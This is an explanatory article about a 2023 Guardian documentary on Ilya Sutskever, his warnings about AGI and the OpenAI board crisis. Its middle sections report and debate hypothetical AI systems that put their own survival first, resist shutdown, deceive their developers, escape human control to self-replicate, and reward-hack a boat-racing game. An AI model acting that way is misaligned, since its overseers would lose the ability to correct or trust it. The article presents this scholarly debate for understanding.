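# The Guardian documentary "Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world" (2023)

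## What is the film, and where did its footage come from?

"Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world" is a short documentary about the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Norwegian film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei made it, and the Guardian published it online on 2 November 2023, when Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist. For most of the film, he talks about the machines he expects his field to build and what they might do to people. Hessen Schei had recorded him years earlier for her feature documentary iHuman, which opened in Amsterdam in November 2019. The short film mixes that footage with news clips from 2023, so viewers can easily think Sutskever is talking about ChatGPT when he was speaking in 2019 or earlier.

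His main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines on camera as a computer system that can do any job or task a human does, but better. This definition covers only performance, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or working like a brain. He also talks about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. A system can be capable but poorly aligned. For example, a program instructed to raise a company's profits might do so very effectively through fraud.

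### Sutskever before the film

Sutskever, born in 1986 in the Soviet city of Gorky, moved to Israel at five and to Canada at sixteen. At the University of Toronto he studied under Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer has written. Few scientists backed the idea at the time, according to *Heard It Through the AI*, a U of T Magazine profile of Sutskever. In 2012, Hinton, Sutskever and a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, won a major international image-recognition competition with a neural network called AlexNet, and their win persuaded much of the field that Hinton had been right.

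Google hired Sutskever the following year. There he worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Viet Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network turns one string of words into another, as in translation. He was also one of many researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program. At the end of 2015 he left to found OpenAI in San Francisco with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others.

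In 2023 a non-profit owned and controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm, in which Microsoft was the major investor (Brownell, 2023, *Canadian Ilya Sutskever at the centre of Sam Altman firestorm*, The Logic). Sutskever sat on the non-profit's board. That year he and his colleague Jan Leike began leading a "superalignment" team, whose task was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

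Almost none of this had happened when Hessen Schei filmed Sutskever. He was then the chief scientist of OpenAI, a well-funded laboratory that most people had never heard of and that would not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

### Hessen Schei and iHuman

Hessen Schei has made independent documentaries since 1996. She studied social anthropology in Norway and film production at the University of Texas in Austin. According to Oslo Pix's festival biography, *Tonje Hessen Schei*, most of her films "question the systems of power that shape our world". *Play Again* (2010) is about children and digital media. She is best known for *Drone* (2014), about the CIA's secret drone war, which won the Amanda and Gullruten awards for best documentary. Cinephil, the sales agent for *iHUMAN*, likens these awards to a Norwegian Oscar and a Norwegian Emmy on its page for that film. Her *Praying for Armageddon*,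 about evangelical fundamentalists' influence in the United States, came out in 2023, the same year as the Guardian short.

iHuman follows on from *Drone* fairly directly. One passage deals with Project Maven, the disputed Google project that, by the account of the Norwegian paper Ny Tid, used algorithms to teach drones to select human targets. But the film ranges much wider than weapons. The British Council's *iHuman* entry carries the producers' own label for it, "a political thriller about artificial intelligence, power and social control". The film takes in Chinese surveillance of the Uyghurs, predictive policing, and the use of personal data to sway voters. Between the interviews an animated shape, the work of the visual-effects artist Theodor Groeneboom, grows and changes to stand for an AI that develops itself.

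The interviewees disagree on many points. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, seems content to be what he calls "a stepping stone in the evolution of the universe towards higher complexity". Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who studies what algorithms can infer about people from their data, thinks privacy is already gone. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also appear, as do warier interviewees such as the technology journalist Kara Swisher and the human rights lawyer Philip Alston.

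*iHuman* had its world premiere on 23 November 2019 at the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam (IDFA). IDFA's page for the film and the British Council give its length as 99 minutes, though Cinephil lists 95. After a screening the next day, Edward Snowden, who had exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, joined the director, Hessen Schei, by Skype from Moscow. *From Moscow to Amsterdam for AI*, Business Doc Europe's report on that discussion, quotes Hessen Schei as saying that what shocked her most in making the film was the power of the big technology companies and the sight of "a few white, young and very rich men" making decisions for most of humanity.

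In *iHuman*, an interview with the same trade site, Business Doc Europe, she also said she had spent "close to 5 years on the inside of the AI industry" and had come to believe that AI would equal or surpass human intelligence very soon. Many people thought her subjects were deluded, but she did not. So she already took Sutskever's central prediction seriously before she returned to his interviews for the short, though she distrusted the industry he worked in.

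Sutskever has a large part in iHuman, and the British Council lists him with Schmidhuber and Kosinski as its principal cast. Ny Tid's reviewer describes him in a minimalist home, walking on a treadmill while he works at a computer and explains that general AI is on its way. He was obscure enough then that writers described him inaccurately. Business Doc Europe introduced him as chief scientist at "Elon Musk's OpenAI". In *iHuman*, a review for the site Filmuforia, Taylor (2020) called him a "psychographic specialist", which sounds much more like Kosinski.

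In the feature, Sutskever's forecasts are part of a long argument about who controls the technology and whom they use it against. The short film cuts Schmidhuber, Kosinski and the lawyers, and with them most of that argument, leaving Sutskever's account of the machines themselves.

### How the short film is built

Sutskever speaks almost without interruption. The transcript that David Varga posted on the discussion forum LessWrong includes no narrator and no second expert to dispute Sutskever's claims. The only other substantial voices come from news broadcasts about events of 2023 or the months just before. One clip covers the open letter of March 2023 in which more than 1,300 technology leaders, researchers and others asked for a pause in AI development. In another, broadcasters discuss ChatGPT as a "watershed moment". A third covers a Microsoft study's conclusion that GPT-4, which OpenAI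 released in March 2023, was an early and still incomplete form of AGI.

Coverage of iHuman confirms that at least some of Sutskever's words in the 2023 film predate it. In 2019 Business Doc Europe quoted his warning that unless developers program the first AGIs correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. Varga's transcript of the 2023 film contains almost the same sentence. Ny Tid's review of iHuman also quotes him on AI's capacity to create "an infinitely stable dictatorship", a line that appears near the start of the 2023 film.

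The film-makers' cutting does something to these old remarks, and two places in the transcript show it well. Near the beginning Sutskever runs through the dangers he foresees, among them fake news, cyberattacks and automated weapons. A newsreader then announces the open letter. Directly afterwards Sutskever is back:

> "Playing God, scientists have been accused of playing God for a while"

He goes on to say that his field is nonetheless, in a real sense, creating something very different from anything before it. The letter appeared more than three years after iHuman's premiere, so it could not have prompted his remark about playing God. But because the film presents the letter first, he seems to be answering his peers' call for a halt and partly conceding their point.

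The other case comes in the middle of the film. The clip about the Microsoft study ends with the claim that GPT-4 is an incomplete "artificial general intelligence system". Immediately afterwards, Sutskever is heard defining AGI and saying there is some probability that it will arrive "pretty soon". He said this before GPT-4 or its predecessor, GPT-3, existed, but the edit makes it sound as if OpenAI's chief scientist is assessing the company's newest product. By the time of the Amsterdam premiere, the most advanced language model OpenAI had released was GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph but tended to become incoherent after that.

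The age of the footage matters most when Sutskever talks about time. His "pretty soon" is measured from the day of filming, as is his forecast that computers for neural networks will become perhaps 100,000 times faster "in a small number of years". He made his remark that not many people have yet realised what is coming before ChatGPT was released. After a year of heavy news coverage of ChatGPT, it sounds out of touch unless the viewer knows when he said it.

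The Guardian's published description of the film said that the conversations were several years old. News in Levels' *AI scientist documentary* (2023), a summary for people learning English, repeated both that fact and the connection with iHuman. The summary dates the interviews to between 2016 and 2019, while Sutskever was "creating the chat model", which can only mean early forerunners of ChatGPT. It follows the Guardian's wording, so it doesn't independently confirm those years, but any footage that also appears in iHuman must have been shot before iHuman premiered. A description beside a video is easy to miss, however. Brownell's article quotes the film in the present tense, as what Sutskever "expresses", and doesn't indicate that he said it at least four years earlier.

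### The release date

The Guardian published the short on 2 November 2023, according to Varga, who posted during OpenAI's board crisis later that month. The crisis began on 17 November, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and ended when it took him back days later. News in Levels had already published a summary of the film on 7 November, so the film could not have been a response to the crisis. Some film databases date it to 26 November, but that cannot be right, because both the News in Levels summary and Brownell's quotation from the film on 20 November are earlier.

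The databases are also unreliable on the film's length. FlickList's *Ilya* entry lists 33 minutes, but Varga's transcript, including news clips, is roughly a thousand words, which takes seven or eight minutes to say at an ordinary pace. Even allowing for pauses and music, a 33-minute film would have to go without speech for most of its running time.

When the Guardian released the film, Altman was running OpenAI and Sutskever sat on its board. Fifteen days later, the board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. The transcript contains neither Altman's name nor any mention of the board.

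## What does Sutskever argue in the film?

Sutskever talks about machines that nobody has built yet and what goals they might have. He thinks that AGI may come soon, that it could treat people badly without malice, and that countries should therefore build it together. He makes these points in separate remarks, some only a sentence long, and viewers have to connect them into an argument themselves. Varga's transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the newsreaders' lines are easy to pick out because they deal with ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the open letter.

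### Promises and dangers

Sutskever begins with the benefits, calling AI "a great thing" because it will solve "all the problems that we have today", and he names employment, disease and poverty. Employment is an odd item on that list, since an AGI that did every job better than people would remove the need to hire them. Whether people then lived well would depend on who owned the machines and how they shared the proceeds. He asks "who will benefit and who will not", but doesn't answer.

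He turns to the harms almost at once. Fake news will become "a million times worse", cyberattacks will be "much more extreme", and there will be "totally automated AI weapons". AI could also create "infinitely stable dictatorships". He doesn't explain this last claim, but presumably the reason is that dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, and automated weapons and surveillance would do much of their work without that risk. In all these cases, a person uses AI against other people, and the AI does what its owner wants. Most of his later warnings are about machines with their own goals.

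He introduces that danger after the clip about the open letter and the remark about playing God. He says his field will definitely be able to create "completely autonomous beings with their own goals", and that once they are much smarter than humans, it will be important that their goals match ours. He then explains that he is drawn to the work by basic questions about what learning, thinking and experience are and how the brain works. He likes to ask, "What can our systems not do, that humans definitely do?" Each answer gives his laboratory something to work on next.

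### Deep learning and evolution

Sutskever calls technology "a force of nature" and finds it very similar to biological evolution. He is most interested in the similarity between evolution and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Evolution is a simple process in which mutations occur and "you keep the good ones, the ones that survive", but over enough generations it produces a human body, which nobody fully understands. Deep learning also has a simple rule, which moves information from the data into the model. Developers "just keep repeating this process", and the complexity of the data ends up in the model. An engineer can therefore know exactly how a model was produced but have little idea how it works.

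The usual rule is gradient descent. The computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers would shrink the error, then nudges them all accordingly. It repeats this very many times with more examples.

The comparison works well as an explanation of why models are so hard to understand, but it has little use beyond that. Mutations are random and are tested across huge numbers of individuals, many of which die young, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network in a direction calculated to help. Evolution also favours organisms that leave descendants, while training favours networks that score well on an objective their developers chose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent on a training objective as the most salient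 selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. That pressure makes a network better at its task, and rewards staying in existence only if that happens to help with the task. The comparison therefore lends little support to Sutskever's later claim that natural selection will favour machines intent on survival, though viewers who hear both within a few minutes could easily think it does.

After the clips about ChatGPT and GPT-4, Sutskever says the first AGIs will be "very, very large data centres", packed with specialised processors and using as much energy as 10 million homes. At American rates of household electricity use, that is roughly 12 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large nuclear reactors. The autonomous beings he spoke of earlier would therefore physically be industrial plants that need land, power and funding.

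### The warning, step by step

The rest of the film contains the main argument. With the remarks joined up, it runs like this:

1. AGI may come soon. It may also take much longer, and many experts doubt that it will come at all, but the chance of an early arrival is high enough "that we should take it seriously".
2. The "beliefs and desires of the first AGIs" will be extremely important, so developers must program them correctly.
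3. If developers fail, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritise their own survival above all else".
4. Such systems won't hate people. They will treat them as people treat animals when they want a highway between two cities, and nobody asks the animals for permission.
5. Teams that race to build AGI first will have less time to make sure that it "will care deeply for humans".
6. Several countries should therefore build AGI in cooperation.

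Sutskever's claim about timing is modest. He gives no date or probability, and he needs sceptics only to be less than certain. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at one in ten can agree with him, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But almost nothing could count against the claim, because he has already allowed for a long wait.

He is less clear about why the *first* AGIs matter so much. Presumably they would help build later ones and pass on any mistakes in their goals. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors.

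### Would natural selection favour selfish machines?

Sutskever mentions natural selection in one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, makes the full case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without being alive. They differ from one another, developers build new ones from old code, data and designs, and companies copy whatever sells.

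Harmful traits come in through competition. Hendrycks imagines one firm that forbids its AI agent to break the law and another that only tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents behave alike on most days, but when an undetected crime would be profitable, only the second is free to commit it. Its owner does better, and other firms copy it. Similarly, an agent that has become part of its owner's daily business is more likely to be running next year than one that is simple to switch off, even if neither wants anything. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, so the word covers a program that takes someone's job without any notion of what a person is.

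Evolution sometimes produces kindness. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, who may return the favour, and many animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI. They would have little to offer a far more capable AI in return, and he points out that they are much more closely related to cows than to AI.

Hendrycks is more pessimistic than Sutskever in one respect. In the film, natural selection takes over if developers program the first AGIs badly, which implies that good programming would prevent it. Hendrycks expects careful developers to lose to careless ones, because somebody will build the less scrupulous agent anyway. If he is right, programming the first AGI well would only delay this.

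The mathematics behind this is the Price equation. In its simplest form, which assumes that copies faithfully resemble their originals, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the strength of some trait, such as a tendency to resist shutdown, w is the number of copies each system leaves, and a bar marks an average. If systems with more of the trait leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads; if they leave fewer, it dwindles. The equation applies equally to wolves, which evolved by natural selection, and to poodles, which people bred. It doesn't determine which traits lead to more copies, and the dispute about AI is almost entirely over that question.

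*The Selfish Machine?*, an objection to Hendrycks by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, opens with Sutskever's sentence from this film. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody is choosing. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind. In their view, AI is still domesticated because people control its reproduction by deciding which models to develop, release and withdraw. That doesn't necessarily make it safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines. But AI that is dangerous because people wanted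 it to be is a different problem from the one Sutskever describes.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. In an appendix he argues that the people nominally in charge often have little real choice, because competition forces a company to select whatever keeps it competitive. By that reasoning, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This is a fair point about companies, but it doesn't settle what competition rewards. If customers and regulators punish unruly systems, competition will favour docile ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI spreads by pleasing its users, so selection makes it submissive and sycophantic, and the danger is that it reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, which can do real harm but is very different from an AI putting its own survival first.

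In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels replied to the domestication argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them, and think AI is drifting towards the latter. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on his blog. One objection is that when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anybody can copy and alter the model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders produced the dog breeds, and that many breeders with different aims make one uniformly selfish type less likely.

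Their better objection is that AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that has kept humans in charge of their animals, whereas farmers bred cattle for milk, which made them no harder to control. Boudry answers that chess computers have become vastly stronger and are no harder to control. That shows that skill alone doesn't bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program has no information about its operators and can act only on the board, whereas Sutskever is talking about a system that can do any job, including those of the people who guard it.

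The exchange continued in the journal PNAS with a short commentary by Boudry and a response from the three scientists, *Reply to Boudry* (2026). The scientists argue that even careful breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry correctly points out that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either, but one badly bred dog can do only limited harm, so their ignorance was less dangerous.

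They also disagree about deception. Boudry and Friederich argue that the idea of a selfish AI hiding its selfishness from its breeders is circular, because the system would already have to be selfish. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives a system leverage over people whether or not it evolved, and that the system could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with variations, which could allow blind selection to begin.

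Both camps fear that outcome. Boudry and Friederich call it "going feral" and agree that it could gravely endanger human societies, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The scientists want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the Hungarian HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The two camps disagree about how near the danger is, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a reproducible test of when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) had already criticized Hendrycks for making his argument in words when a formal model would help. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* makes a first attempt at such a model, and notes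 that humans will at least initially decide which lineages get computing power.

Sutskever therefore omits a step, because bad programming doesn't start natural selection by itself. For that to happen, either AI systems must escape human control and copy themselves, or competition must reward selfishness in the systems people choose.

### The highway

The highway analogy requires an AI with great power, a conflict over something that both it and people need, and too little concern for people to change the outcome. It doesn't depend on natural selection or on the AI hating people. Sutskever describes such a conflict when he predicts that solar panels and data centres will probably cover "the entire surface of the earth", which would leave little room for people. Hendrycks makes the same point with gorillas, which are at risk of extinction although most humans have no wish to harm them. The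 gorilla comparison goes back to Stuart Russell, also interviewed in iHuman, who called it the "gorilla problem".

Sutskever's version is harsher because he says people "have a lot of affection for" animals and build the road anyway. A mildly benevolent AGI might treat people the same way, which may be why he wants one that cares deeply. Some countries do build tunnels for toads and bridges for deer, but only because people decided to.

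The analogy depends on AGI having goals of its own. Sutskever limits it to systems that are "truly autonomous and operating on their own behalf", and Boudry disputes that AI would have this kind of autonomy. He argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives and a sense of self, while a program has narrow targets and sits idle until somebody gives it a task. The standard answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so even a system with a mundane task has reason to do both. Boudry finds this speculative. Sutskever doesn't mention it, though it would support his argument better than natural selection does, because it doesn't require generations of competing machines.

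### The race, and who should build AGI

Competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the costly settlements helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power also grew safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that commercial pressure would lower its standards. But Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers understand how a reactor core can melt, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and its makers can't follow its inner workings.

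A race to be first also differs from an ordinary market. An airline sells tickets for decades and has a reputation to protect, but a team that believes the first AGI will settle everything has little reason to think about its reputation afterwards. Sutskever's reasoning here seems sound, as long as the teams share his belief about what is at stake.

Sutskever's remedy, given in a single sentence, is that countries should "somehow" build AGI together. With less competition, builders could take their time and would face less pressure to choose ruthless systems. Hendrycks also calls for "unprecedented multi-lateral cooperation", and he cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rival nations can agree to limit a danger. But those treaties mostly commit governments to hold back, whereas Sutskever wants them to jointly build something that each would much rather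 own alone. He doesn't explain how the partners would catch a member with a secret project, who would control the finished system, or why the country in the lead would join. A joint AGI would also concentrate enormous power in one place, which is hard to reconcile with his fear of dictatorships that never end. And if AGI development is like an avalanche, a "huge unstoppable force", as he says, cooperation could perhaps steer it but not halt it.

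He says even less about how to align an AGI. He wants its goals to match ours, and wants it to act in our best interests and care deeply for humans, but he doesn't distinguish between these aims. A doctor acting in a patient's best interests may refuse to prescribe drugs the patient wants. People's goals also conflict, as his own examples of weapons and dictators show, and he doesn't say whose should count. The only method he gives is that developers must program the first AGIs correctly. This is hard to reconcile with his account of deep learning, in which nobody writes the model's goals line by line. Developers choose a score, and the system learns whatever raises it. Hendrycks describes an AI agent that earned points in a boat-racing game by hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle past the same three targets indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and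 it outscored agents that followed the course. In the film nobody asks Sutskever how he would avoid such results, or why, as chief scientist of a laboratory trying to build AGI, he is taking part in a race he considers dangerous.

At the end of the film, Sutskever says the future "is going to be good for the AI regardless" and that "it would be nice" if it were good for humans too. This wording is mild after his talk of an avalanche and a planet covered in solar panels. He also assumes that things can go well or badly for an AI, which is far from obvious, and "regardless" goes further than his own argument allows. If natural selection took over, as he fears, AIs might spend their future fighting one another. Hendrycks thinks unchecked evolution would be bad for AIs too, because it rewards endless arms races that waste resources and leave nobody better off.

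## How was the film received, and does it explain the OpenAI board crisis?

Critics reviewed iHuman, which included Sutskever's interviews, about three years before the Guardian short came out. In December 2020 the Guardian's critic, Cath Clarke, gave the feature three stars out of five. She called the comparison between people and animals extraordinary and found the film doom-laden. Rotten Tomatoes quotes her praise for the interviews: "Hessen Schei's real coup here is the range and calibre of her interviews."

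Taylor, writing in Filmuforia, gave the film four stars and counted Sutskever among its most "helpful and persuasive" speakers, but got his job wrong. Ferrell (2020) was less enthusiastic in *iHUMAN*, a review for the site disappointment media. Ferrell found the interviews "hit or miss", praised Schmidhuber's and didn't mention Sutskever. Ferrell's main complaint was that the film covers so much that parts of it feel superficial.

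One Room With A View (2020) likened iHuman to a horror film and judged it "informative but unhelpful" because it has "no call to action". When Business Doc Europe asked what comfort viewers could take from the film, Hessen Schei offered very little and said that most of the money in AI was going into "spying, brainwashing and killing".

The short film has only one speaker and one subject, so it avoids the problem that bothered Ferrell. But it is no more useful to viewers who want to know what they can do, because the only remedy Sutskever offers is one that governments would have to carry out.

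One Room With A View's review of iHuman opens with the same four dangers, in the same order, that Sutskever lists at the start of the short, so he very probably gives that list in iHuman too.

In a 2022 Rotten Tomatoes review, a viewer called iHuman a "political scare-piece" and the wrong choice for anyone curious about the pursuit of AGI. The Guardian short is much closer to what that viewer wanted.

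### Before and after 17 November

No newspaper or film magazine seems to have reviewed the short itself. In the fifteen days before the board dismissed Altman, it attracted little notice in print apart from the News in Levels summary for language learners. Even Varga, who thought it "extremely well-made", reposted it, with the transcript, only a couple of days into the crisis. It had 221,000 views by then, a respectable number for a short documentary, but we can't tell from a single count how many of those viewers came because of the crisis.

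Varga recommended the film partly as a "useful reference point" for how the public might see Sutskever. This was sensible, since anyone who searched for his name that weekend could find several minutes of him talking about machines too powerful to care about people. The same post appeared on a second forum, where the only comment was an automated summary. According to the summary, Sutskever thinks AGI is "highly probable soon", which is more confident than anything he says about its timing in the film.

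Journalists also needed to explain quickly who Sutskever was. In a profile written on 20 November, Brownell used the film for the section headed "The fear". She described a man who yearned for AGI and feared it, and quoted his predictions about solar panels and about a future that is good for the AI regardless. She left out his remark that teams racing to build AGI will have less time to make it safe, although that remark is more relevant to a quarrel inside an AI company than either prediction.

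Fortune had published its own profile two days earlier, *Who is Ilya Sutskever, the man at the center of OpenAI's leadership* (Mollman, 2023). It drew on a newer source, a long interview that Sutskever had given MIT Technology Review in October 2023. In the interview, he said that his new focus was preventing superintelligence from going rogue, and he thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years. He had also changed his terms since Hessen Schei filmed him, and by 2023 he was using "AGI" for a machine that matches people and reserving "superintelligence" for one that outdoes them.

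Fortune's readers therefore got much more recent opinions than The Logic's did. This made little difference to the portrait, because Sutskever's basic worry was the same in both. But printing a profile of his fears beside the news that he had helped dismiss his chief executive strongly suggests to readers that the fears were the reason.

### Five days in November

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever told him over a video call, reportedly reading from a script. Several members had left the board that year, which left Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, with a majority. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board.

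That weekend the directors spoke to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI, but the talks ended almost immediately. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and more than 700 OpenAI employees had signed a letter calling on the board to resign.

Sutskever signed it too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he now "deeply regrets" his part in the affair and would quit unless the board resigned. When Altman's return was settled on Wednesday, Sutskever wrote that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was. He lost his own seat on the board. According to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*, Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever.

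### "What did Ilya see?"

The board's brief statement about candour satisfied almost nobody. On Thursday 23 November the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who usually ridicules people afraid of AI, asked on X, "what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk replied that something had scared Sutskever enough that he wanted to fire Altman. *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) discusses this exchange alongside a Reuters report from the same day that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a new AI that might threaten humanity. OpenAI then acknowledged to its staff a project called Q*, which could reportedly do basic mathematics and which some employees thought might be a breakthrough towards AGI.

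Together, these reports made a good story about a scientist who sees something frightening in the laboratory and tries to stop the man who wants to sell it. The Guardian film fits this story well because it shows the same scientist predicting what such a machine would do.

There is evidence that safety was part of the dispute. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed over how fast to commercialise AI products and what OpenAI should do to limit harm to the public. After the dismissal, Sutskever told staff that the board had done its duty to the non-profit's mission of building AGI that benefits all of humanity. He also held intense beliefs about AGI. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) relate the journalist Karen Hao's account of his plans for a bunker. A researcher who was present when he revealed them told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would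 bring about "a rapture. Literally a rapture."

Sutskever held the views in the film by 2019 and worked with Altman for four more years, so those views can't by themselves explain why he acted in November 2023. His later testimony makes it unlikely that a sudden discovery prompted him.

### What Sutskever said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the company's non-profit mission, and Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* called the testimony his first public account of the crisis. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before it happened, which means since about the time of ChatGPT's release and well before the reports about Q*. He waited because removal wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not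 obviously friendly with Sam", and departures in 2023 created that majority.

Sutskever's case against Altman was mainly about honesty. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page document. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the document using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

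Many of the complaints in the document could apply to the head of any badly run company. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting a demand by Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He also repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once led, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour.

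The conflict was partly personal. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and one heading in the document includes the charge that Altman was undermining Sutskever himself. Resentment may have mattered as much as fear, though outsiders can't know how much either one contributed.

Some of the evidence was also weak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people involved. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and he thinks the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. These admissions weaken his charges against Altman but cast little doubt on his motive, since he says he fully believed what Murati told him.

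### Where honesty and safety meet

At least one of the charges was about both lying and safety. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023, and a safety board that the document calls the DSB. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the matter. If a chief executive misleads colleagues about a safety review, the distinction between lying and safety hardly matters. But under questioning Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had also come to realise that he hadn't known at the time whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

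At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever connected the two himself. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that the way Altman behaved would not help anyone reach a "grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely as one.

At most, the film probably helps explain why Sutskever cared so much about who ran OpenAI. A chief scientist who expects his company to build an ordinary product can put up with a boss he distrusts, or resign, but he has much more reason to care who is in charge if he expects it to build a machine that might cover the earth in data centres. In the deposition, Sutskever compared choosing who runs AGI to "choosing between different politicians", and thought a saint would find it very hard to get the job. In the film, he worries about the AGI's goals but hardly at all about the character of the person who owns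 it.

His testimony calls for some caution because lawyers chose the questions, and their case was about a charity and its leaders' promises. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." A witness in such a case would talk mostly about honesty even if he had been very worried about AGI. Sutskever also owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. That gave him a reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of its chief executive somewhat more believable.

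Sutskever's behaviour during the crisis is better evidence, and much of it doesn't fit the idea that fear drove him. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her from the board.

Sutskever was also "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic. It would have joined two of the leading competitors in the race he describes as dangerous in the film, yet the only reason he gave was "I just didn't want to." The other directors were much more supportive.

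Sutskever then helped to bring Altman back. He testified that he signed the employees' letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Toner had told the company's executives that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no. This shows that he didn't think Altman's leadership was so dangerous that OpenAI's collapse would be better. He may still have been worried about safety when he signed, because if the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, they could have carried on the same work with no non-profit board above them.

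### The other side's account

Altman testified the day after Sutskever. He rejected the testimony that had portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI's new directors had earlier hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In March 2024, the company announced the investigation's finding that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

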